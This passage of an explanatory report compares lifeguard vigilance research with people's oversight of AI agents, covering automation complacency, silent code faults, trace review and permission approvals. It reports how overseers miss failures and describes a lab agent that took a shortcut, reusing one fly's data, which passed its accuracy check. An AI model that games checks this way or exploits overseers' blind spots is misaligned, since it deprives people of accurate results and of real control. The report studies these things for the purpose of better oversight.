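Laxton and Crundall object that a five-second disappearance is unrealistically fast, given the longer struggles Pia observed. The speed probably made detection rates lower than they would be for most drownings. But some people vanish this quickly, including five who sank immediately in Carballo-Fazanes and Bierens's videos.

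### Why looking is not noticing

People can miss something in full view when their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, participants counted basketball passes in a video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. *Great Expectations* (2015), a review of the lifeguard's visual task, lists perceptual "blindnesses" among the difficulties of watching a crowded scene.

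Lifeguards also watch for rule-breaking and rough play, which are far more common than drowning. Laxton and Crundall suggest that guards may become more ready to notice these and less ready to notice swimmers in trouble. A guard watching two children push each other may have a motionless swimmer in view and not notice.

Inattentional blindness probably does not explain all the misses in the eye-tracking experiment, because those guards were looking for a disappearance, while Simons and Chabris's participants were not looking for a gorilla. Some guards may have glanced at the swimmer early in the 3.5 seconds, when little was visibly wrong. Others may have suspected something but not felt sure enough to report it. Eye tracking does not show how the guards interpreted what they saw.

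A disappearance is also hard to notice in itself. A guard can see a splash as it happens, even without having watched that swimmer before. But once a swimmer has sunk out of sight, the guard sees only the people who remain, all behaving normally, and has to remember who was there to notice that someone is missing. In the animated scene, this meant telling 62 swimmers from 63. People can keep track of only a few moving objects at once, and real swimmers change places, leave the water and dive under on purpose.

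### What experienced guards do differently

Experienced guards did better in Page and colleagues' experiment. Without the clue, 19% of them reported the disappearance, compared with none of the less experienced guards. With the clue, the rates were 32% and 17%. Page and colleagues estimate that experienced guards were about five times as likely to detect the disappearance. The size of this advantage is uncertain because, judging from the percentages, only about 12 of the 69 guards were less experienced, and just two of them ever reported the disappearance.

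The two groups moved their eyes in much the same way, so experience seems to have helped guards interpret what they saw. *Changes in Lifeguards’ Hazard Detection and Eye Movements with Experience* (Smith, Long and colleagues, 2020) also found that experienced beach guards noticed more hazards than less experienced ones, with no difference in eye movements. In *Testing and Training Lifeguard Visual Search*, Laxton (2019) compared lifeguards with other people, using acted drownings and footage of real swimmers in distress at an American wave pool. The lifeguards detected more drownings, but their eye movements were no different. Laxton concluded that they were better at recognising a drowning swimmer once they looked at one.

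Not all the evidence agrees. WIRH cites a study of 16 Belgian beach guards in which experienced guards held their gaze for longer, which may have let them take in more detail. Experience also does not ensure that guards look at what matters. *Do Lifeguards Monitor the Events They Should?* (Lanagan-Leitzel and Moore, 2010) tracked people's eyes as they watched clips of real swimmers. Lifeguards looked at 54% of the events that needed attention, and people with a few minutes of training looked at 49%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

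A pool manager can see whether a guard's head is moving and whether the guard is facing the water. But if good guards differ from poor ones mainly in how they interpret what they see, the manager could watch a good guard and a poor one scan the pool in the same way and not know which would notice a drowning swimmer.

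## How do time on watch, crowds and rarity affect detection?

The experiments described so far were short. Page and colleagues' beach scene, for example, lasted 12 minutes, whereas a British pool lifeguard may watch the water for an hour without a break. The participants also expected drownings, but on most real shifts nobody drowns.

### Why detection falls during a watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate their job. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps, like the hand of a clock, and had to report the rare double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour watch. Psychologists call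 this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

Researchers disagree about why detection declines with time on watch. According to overload theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the watcher can restore it. According to underload theories, the task is so dull that the mind drifts. Both have some support. Detection tends to fall further when the task is more demanding or the watcher is short of sleep, as overload theories predict. But people also report more stray thoughts as a task goes on, and they do better when researchers make the task more varied, which fits underload theories.

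If guards miss swimmers because their attention runs out, the risk is greatest at crowded pools. If they miss them because their minds wander, quiet pools are dangerous too, and so are AI systems that nearly always work.

Some theories combine the two. In the resource-control account, the supply of attention stays constant, but the watcher gradually loses control over it and more of it goes to unrelated thoughts. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) reports that detection and mental control decline together, although the correlation is fairly small. Others propose that people watch best when the demands are moderate. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one experiment in which detection fell during easy and hard tasks but not during a moderate one, and another that failed to reproduce this result.

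People may also demand more evidence before they report a signal after a long stretch in which nothing happens, so part of the decrement may be a change in criterion rather than in sensitivity. Several of the studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review attribute much of the decrement to this change.

Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that the decline in detection over time is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers impose a watch people would never have chosen. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in realistic tests of automated driving and in military surveillance. But they also cite a study of mammogram reading that found no decline, so high stakes may partly prevent it.

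### An hour at an animated pool

*An expert-novice comparison of lifeguard specific vigilance performance* (Sharpe, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes the first test of how well lifeguards keep up detection over a full hour. The 30 participants were ten experienced lifeguards with an average of 112 months' work, ten novices with about two months' work, and ten people who had never been lifeguards. Each person watched nine one-hour animations of a pool, one a day.

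The animations had 16, 32 or 48 bathers, and a drowning took 10, 30 or 90 seconds, for nine combinations. Every five minutes one bather began to tread water and slowly sank without splashing or waving. The bather stayed under for 10 seconds, then resurfaced and swam on. Each hour contained 11 drownings, though participants did not know the number. They clicked a button when they saw one and said where it was.

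| Bathers | Time taken to sink | Experienced guards | Novice guards | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 seconds | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| 16 | 30 seconds | 77% | 70% | 68% |
| 16 | 90 seconds | 87% | 75% | 73% |
| 32 | 10 seconds | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| 32 | 30 seconds | 45% | 14% | 11% |
| 32 | 90 seconds | 56% | 22% | 20% |
| 48 | 10 seconds | 15% | 1% | 2% |
| 48 | 30 seconds | 23% | 5% | 4% |
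| 48 | 90 seconds | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Crowding affected detection far more than the length of the drowning did. Experienced guards caught 74% of the fastest drownings among 16 bathers but only 35% of the slowest among 48, even though the slowest lasted nine times as long. With 32 bathers, experienced guards never caught more than 56%, yet some training bodies and insurers accept one guard for 25 to 40 bathers.

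Averaged over the three speeds, experienced guards detected 79% of drownings with 16 bathers, 46% with 32 and 24% with 48. Multiplying each rate by the size of the crowd gives about 13, 15 and 12, so they did about as well as someone who watched a dozen bathers perfectly and ignored everyone else. The same calculation for the novices gives 11, 4 and 2. Spreading the same attention over more bathers wouldn't explain that drop, so their way of searching seems to have broken down in larger crowds.

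Larger crowds also brought more false alarms. If the guards had only become more reluctant to raise an alarm, there would have been fewer, so the crowd must have made drowning harder to tell from ordinary swimming. Novices did no better overall than people who had never worked as lifeguards, which suggests that the skill comes from experience on the job and not from the certificate. People who are good at the work may also stay in it longer.

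Detection fell during the hour in all three groups. The fall began after about 35 minutes with 16 bathers, and after about five minutes with 32 or 48. But this part of the design is flawed, because each drowning happened at the same time and place in all nine animations, so the later drownings may simply have been harder to see. Sharpe and colleagues suspect that an unusually easy drowning explains a brief improvement by the experienced guards at 25 minutes. Repeating the same locations for nine days may also have taught participants where to look.

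A radar experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) avoided this problem by presenting signals at random times. Forty-eight men watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with 4, 8 or 16 aircraft symbols on the screen. Those with 16 symbols took longer to notice signals as the session went on, while the other two groups did not slow down. This supports the finding that time on watch impairs detection more when there is more to watch.

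### What the workload ratings show

After each hour, participants rated its mental demand from 0 to 100. Experienced guards' ratings averaged 7 to 11 with 16 bathers, 65 to 93 with 32, and 80 to 99 with 48. Novices' ratings started higher, at 46 to 50, and reached 100 in the hardest condition. Demand was highest where detection was worst, and Sharpe and colleagues conclude that their results favour overload as the explanation.

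The ratings are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem. A crowded pool is harder to watch from the first minute, so a high rating at the end does not show that the person's attention ran down during the hour. A person who reports effort may also have been mind wandering. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, early underload theories could not explain why people find dull watching tiring and stressful, but later versions based on mind wandering can.

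Detection also fell during the hours with 16 bathers, which experienced guards rated as almost effortless, so depletion is an unlikely explanation. Sharpe and colleagues accept that the length of the task may have made minds wander. The results would make sense if crowds overload watchers and quiet water lets their minds wander, but the experiment did not measure mind-wandering.

### Where the eyes go as the hour passes

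*Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour* (Sharpe and Smith, 2024) repeated the one-hour task with 108 working lifeguards, tracking their eye movements. The task used 32 bathers, and each drowning lasted 30 seconds. The detection rate of guards with more than 100 months' experience was 27 percentage points higher than that of guards with one to eight years' experience, and 44 points higher than that of guards with a year or less. The most experienced group's detection held up until the seventh drowning, at 35 minutes, while the middle group's had fallen by the second. The least experienced guards caught few drownings from the start and none from the sixth onwards.

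All three groups made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) as the hour went on. Among experienced guards, this decline began at about 25 minutes, ten minutes before their detection fell. They may already have been searching less thoroughly during those ten minutes, although Sharpe and Smith caution that gaze and detection are not tightly linked. Sharpe and Smith did not record false alarms, so we cannot tell from their results whether guards late in the hour saw less or had become more hesitant to report a drowning.

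The evidence on how long guards look at each spot is too inconsistent to support advice on how long they should look. Sharpe and Smith describe experienced guards' fixations as longer than novices', but the averages they report are 2.5 seconds for experienced guards and 3.2 seconds for novices. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, fixations averaged about a third of a second.

### Can a guard scan the whole pool every ten seconds?

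That later experiment tested the 10:20 rule, a common rule in lifeguard training that says a guard should be able to scan the whole zone in 10 seconds and reach its furthest point within another 20. Until July 2023, the Royal Life Saving Society UK's manual called this the most widely used scanning technique in the world. *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards* (Smith, Obine and colleagues, 2025) found no peer-reviewed study supporting the rule.

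They showed 25 lifeguards two half-hour films of about 35 people in a pool, on a screen so wide that the guards had to turn their heads. They told the guards to scan the zone every 10 seconds during one film and to scan however felt comfortable during the other. Water-safety experts had identified 35 hazards in one film and 45 in the other. Qualified lifeguards acted out two drownings in each film, but most hazards were milder, such as a swimmer hanging on a lane rope.

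The guards detected 53% of hazards when told to follow the rule and 50% when they scanned naturally, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual guards detected between 26% and 100% of hazards under the rule. The guards reported about the same mental demand in both conditions.

Eye tracking showed that the instruction made so little difference because guards mostly failed to follow it. Smith and colleagues divided the pool into three areas and checked whether each guard looked at all three in every 10-second period. Guards given the instruction did so 42% of the time, compared with 37% when scanning naturally, and nobody did so for the whole film. When the researchers divided the pool into 15 smaller areas, no guard looked at all of them in any 10-second period.

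A guard made about 22 fixations every 10 seconds, too few to look directly at each of 35 people. Peripheral vision helps guards, who may notice a hazard without looking directly at it. But a manager who orders a full scan every 10 seconds should not assume that guards complete it. The experiment does not show whether such a scan would catch more hazards, because nobody carried it out.

### Why rare events are easier to miss

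Detection also depends on how often there is something to find. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists later experiments that found it with baggage images, skin lesions, driving hazards and moving displays.

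The effect differs from the vigilance decrement, which concerns time on watch. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, so an observer whose attention lapsed could not look again. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert decides to move on. People still miss rare targets in such images, even though they could have looked for longer.

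Rarity also affects professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert mammographers on the same cancers in two settings. According to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the experts missed 30% when cancers were as rare as in normal clinical work and 12% when they were common. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened have cancer.

People may miss an even larger share of targets when the targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A lifeguard who is good at spotting common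 problems could therefore still be poor at spotting a silent drowning.

There are several possible reasons why people miss rare targets. They tend to give up searching sooner and to demand more evidence before saying they have found one. Giving up sooner may matter less at a pool, where lifeguards keep watching. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects giving up sooner as the explanation for misses in moving displays. Some laboratory misses are merely hasty key presses, which people can correct if they get the chance.

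Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose another cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed a larger share of targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of that difference. The evidence relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and the researchers could not control whose mind wandered. If the result holds, rarity harms detection largely by making the task dull, as underload theories would predict.

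The low prevalence effect does not seem to disappear just because a target is dangerous. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (2024) extends it to hazards that drivers have good reason to look for.

Drownings in Sharpe and colleagues' experiment came every five minutes, far more often than lifeguards see them at work. Over about nine years of work, the ten experienced lifeguards in the study had each made an average of 6.1 rescues of people who would otherwise have gone under. If they had watched the water for 500 hours a year (an invented figure), that would be one such rescue every 765 hours, and the animated drownings were about 9,000 times as frequent. Real guards could therefore miss a larger share of drownings than the experiment suggests. However, many real victims splash visibly, which may make them easier to spot than the animated bathers,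 who just sank. The experiment is better evidence of how crowds change detection than of how often guards on duty miss a drowning. Someone who oversees a reliable AI agent also watches for rare events, and may check the agent less closely because it has usually worked, a problem called automation complacency.

### Why a second look is worth less than the first

A guard usually gets more than one chance to notice a swimmer in trouble, and a simple model shows how much those chances ought to help. Suppose the signs of drowning last W seconds and the guard looks at each swimmer every T seconds, which gives W/T looks. Let p be the probability of recognising the drowning on any one look. The guard fails on one look with probability 1 − p. If the looks are independent, the guard fails on all of them with probability (1 − p)^(W/T), so the probability of detection is:

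1 − (1 − p)^(W/T)

If the guard recognises the drowning on half of all looks (p = 0.5) and looks every 10 seconds, a 30-second window gives three looks and an 87.5% chance of detection. A 90-second window gives nine looks and a 99.8% chance. In this model, even a mediocre watcher who looks often enough is almost certain to detect the drowning.

Sharpe and colleagues' results provide a test of this. In the table, p is the experienced guards' detection rate for 10-second drownings, and the model uses it to predict the rates for longer ones.

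| Bathers | 10 seconds, measured | 30 seconds, predicted | 30 seconds, measured | 90 seconds, predicted | 90 seconds, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74% | 98% | 77% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 32 | 37% | 75% | 45% | 98% | 56% |
| 48 | 15% | 39% | 23% | 77% | 35% |

The guards gained far less from the extra time than the model predicts. Slow scanning does not explain the shortfall, because tripling the window triples the number of looks, however far apart they are. Uncertainty about when the window closed does not explain it either. Sharpe and colleagues describe a successful detection in one place as a report before the bather went under, and in another as a report before the bather resurfaced 10 seconds later. Adding those 10 seconds to every window lowers the 90-second predictions to 99.9%, 90% and 56%, which are still well above the measured rates.

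Part of the explanation is that p was not constant. In a 90-second drowning the bather sank very gradually, so on the first few looks they still seemed to be treading water. The looks were also probably not independent. Glare or another swimmer may hide a drowning on one look and still be there 10 seconds later. A guard's mind can wander for several looks in a row. And a guard who has decided that a still swimmer is resting may keep seeing them that way.

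Suppose, for example, that half of all drownings are easy to recognise and half are hard, and that a lifeguard has a 90% chance of recognising an easy one on each look and a 10% chance of recognising a hard one. The average chance on a first look is 50%. But three looks catch 64% of drownings, compared with 87.5% if every drowning had a 50% chance on each look, and nine looks catch 81% instead of 99.8%. The lifeguard catches nearly all the easy cases in the first look or two, so the drownings left for later looks are mostly hard ones.

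*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) tested whether people repeat their misses. Participants searched for a T among Ls, and each display appeared twice, mixed in with hundreds of others. A person who misses 10% of targets on each showing should miss 1% of them both times if the misses are random (0.1 × 0.1), or 10% if they miss the same targets each time.

When the letters were white on plain grey, people missed targets almost entirely at random. When the letters varied in brightness against a mottled background, designed to roughly resemble a mammogram, people missed some of the same targets twice, mostly the faint ones. In a follow-up with eye tracking, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, drew a box around every letter, and people missed fewer of the faint targets, mainly because they looked at places they had otherwise skipped.

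A second look therefore helps most with an obvious failure that the watcher missed by chance, and least with one that is hard to see. If the same holds for text, a person who reads an AI agent's log twice will probably catch an obvious mistake they missed the first time, but may well accept a plausible false figure both times.

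## Do people overseeing AI systems notice failures that give no sign?

The more reliable an AI system is, the more checks it takes to find one mistake. A person who checks all of an agent's work comes across a mistake about once every ten checks if the agent gets one task in ten wrong, but only about once every 1,000 checks if it gets one in 1,000 wrong. Many people respond by checking less (automation complacency). When mistakes are rare, people also tend to miss a larger share of them in the work they do check (the low-prevalence effect).

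### Why people stop checking

Checking less can be sensible when mistakes are rare. Suppose a check takes five minutes, never misses a mistake, and saves ten hours of repairs whenever it finds one. Checking every task then saves time only if more than one task in 120 goes wrong. But this calculation depends on how often the system fails, and people will underestimate that rate if they count unnoticed mistakes as successes.

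Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before running their coding experiment. One checked the AI's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because users become complacent.

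After months of success, people can ignore even obvious warnings. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tesla driver who regularly used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. On the driver's last trip, which ended in a fatal crash, Autopilot ran for 37 minutes. The driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

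People can also defer to a system when they can see evidence that it is wrong. This is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In a randomised experiment cited in the report, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

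### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Some of the best recent measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer before and after the AI's advice. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

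Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened when CORA was wrong:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

CORA was wrong 92 times, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those cases (34%). They were a safeguard against CORA's errors only when they already knew the answer: in all 31 cases, they had answered correctly before they saw CORA's answer. When their own first answer was also wrong, they never reached the right one.

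However, they also often rejected CORA's correct answers. In 61 of the 171 cases where CORA could have corrected them, they kept their own wrong answer or switched to another wrong one. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

Physicians who had started with the right answer were much more likely to abandon it when they thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported CORA's. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because they had just read and rated the sources. A supporting source was also usually a good sign. CORA answered 93% of questions correctly when most raters saw one, and 66% when they did not. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with persuasive sources may also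 have been the hardest to recognise.

Other studies of experts have mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed automation bias at a rate of about 7%, and seemed reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make them defer to the AI more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

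The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, so they may overstate how readily professionals defer to AI.

CORA's physicians had also worked out their own answer first, an advantage that many overseers of AI agents lack. A person who hands a whole task to an agent usually has no answer of their own to compare with its work.

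### Programs that passed their checks

Dissanayake and colleagues tested oversight of delegated work directly. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's program was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a planted fault.

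Participants could hand in a program only after it passed the checks, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

The researchers measured perceived oversight by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the program met every requirement and how thoroughly they had checked it. They measured behavioural oversight by recording actions such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements and running extra tests. They measured effective oversight by how many participants found and fixed each silent fault, as shown in the table.

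| Program's job | Silent fault | Fixed by | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Used the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
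| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. Their confidence hardly depended on whether they had succeeded. Eleven of 12 people missed the fault in the class-times program, yet the group's average confidence was above 4 out of 5. Across all tasks, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed or failed to fix the fault.

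Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the fault and 3.49 when they did not. They apparently had some sense of when they had checked more carefully than usual, but little idea whether they had checked carefully enough.

### Activity without evidence

Most of these failures did not come from people who had stopped checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks. The 43 unsuccessful cases ended at different points:

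| Where the checking stopped | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

In 28 of the 43 cases, people made an extra effort that produced no evidence of the fault. In the program that added up charges, for example, a participant could expose the fault by testing only if they entered a charge and an equal refund, then noticed that the total was not zero. Running the supplied example again might not show anything wrong, and even a careful test of cancelled charges would miss the fault.

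Some participants also left the checking to the agent. One asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write the tests. This can work only if the person understands what the tests cover. By contrast, a participant working on the tags program realised that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, so they wrote a test that did, and the program failed it.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference is presumably time spent on the repair. Time explains only part of the results, because people spent longer on the class-times program than on the charges program (8.7 minutes against 6.1) and did far worse on it.

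Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, and a watch recorded their heart rate and breathing, but neither reliably indicated who would find a fault. An employer who monitored these signals would be in much the same position as a pool manager who can see a lifeguard's head moving but can't tell whether the lifeguard would notice someone drowning.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. They fixed 51% of silent faults in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. The proportion who made extra checks stayed at about 92%, so they improved by choosing more targeted tests and interpreting the results better. Overseers at work seldom get this kind of feedback, because no one can tell them about undiscovered faults.

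A visible failure may also make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible one. When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect is not established, but it is worth testing in a larger experiment.

The overall rate of 39% may not apply elsewhere, because success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the fault. The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted making less effort for that reason. On the other hand, four of each person's six programs had a fault. A reliable agent would produce faults much less often, which should make them easier to miss.

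### Correct results from faulty methods

A planted fault in a program at least produces a wrong output for some input. But Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where an AI agent made a mistake and its output still looked right.

The researchers had asked the agent to analyse data from videos of fruit flies. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the flies' speeds when a small light was on and when it was off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. Instead, the agent copied one fly's data and used it for all the others.

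That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the result fell within the permitted margin of error and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its result.

The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer for another group of flies. It also throws away the differences between individual flies, which a scientist needs to judge whether the light had a real effect. Someone who studied only the final figures could not have found the problem.

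The project's lead researcher also described an error that can leave a graph looking plausible. In this task, an agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as "swing" (in the air) or "stance" (on the ground). It calculates the leg's speed, smooths out the noise and labels speeds above a threshold as swing. It must also line up these labels with a separate record of when the fly was walking.

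The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame. The first frame of a ten-frame swing is then labelled stance, and the first frame after the swing is labelled swing.

If the data in an analysis of a walking fly is shifted by one frame, the code still runs without an error message. The researcher does a quick visual check by plotting the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions unless something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. But the legs still alternate after a one-frame shift, so the error can pass this check. Passi and Singh say this type of error sometimes occurs, but their cases come from one laboratory and show what such failures look like, not how common they are.

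### Finding errors in a trace

An AI agent's output can hide a mistake, so users might look for it in the trace, the record of what the agent did. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They used Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent browses the web while the user follows its actions in a log with screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

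In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family that visited the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, which may account for some of the difference.

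People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. That is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in one step. The flowchart, which emphasized the process most, may have encouraged this reasoning.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the log. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the log.

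Judging by the published averages, participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so even this small gain did not come from catching more errors. The whole difference came from two correct answers that participants rejected when using the ordinary log.

The new interface did help people find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). The interface may have contributed by showing a green tick whenever the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but its results don't support the assumption that a clearer trace leads to better oversight.

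### Approving one action at a time

Some agents ask for permission before each action, which gives the overseer much less to read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them requests they ought to refuse.

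Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew the company was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

About 17% of testers refused a dangerous command when it came early in a session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests. This resembles a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve requests from the start.

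Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, so they may have read less carefully than people with something to lose. Even so, a miss rate of 86% for a danger stated in the request is strong evidence that many people approve requests without reading them.

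According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Some may have reasonably decided that approving hundreds of routine commands was a poor use of their attention.

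### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse the more people use agents. An overseer typically has a job to finish as well, and the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. Repeated requests for approval cause fatigue. The overseer also gets less practice at the work, and so gradually loses the skill needed to judge it.

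The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation." Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare cases it cannot handle. Those are the hardest cases, and people now face them with less practice.

Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with studies of overreliance on AI, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, so it does not establish that overseers catch fewer failures after months of supervising an agent. To show that, researchers would need to test the same overseers repeatedly over a long period.

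In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, so losing programming skill would probably make people worse overseers. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also said that their own coding skills were getting rusty. But in the experiment, people who often used agents did no better or worse than those who seldom did. With 36 participants, the experiment could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

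Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, which are harder to follow. The improvement between rounds of the coding experiment supports the objection, since it shows that people can learn to check better within a single session. But it also suggests that people need to find out about their mistakes in order to adapt. Mitchell and colleagues add that training agents on careless approvals could reward work that merely looks right.

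### Failures that people catch

People reliably catch some failures, such as those that produce a failed test or an error message. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified the faults that caused visible failures. The experiment's design partly explains this, because participants could not hand in a program that failed its checks. Nine of 12 people also fixed the silent fault in the charges program, perhaps because most people know how a refund should change a bill.

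The physicians who kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases had a correct answer in mind and a reason to doubt CORA's. Users who reject an agent's plan may likewise be comparing it with their own idea of how to do the job. Overseers seem to do best when a failure contradicts what they expect.

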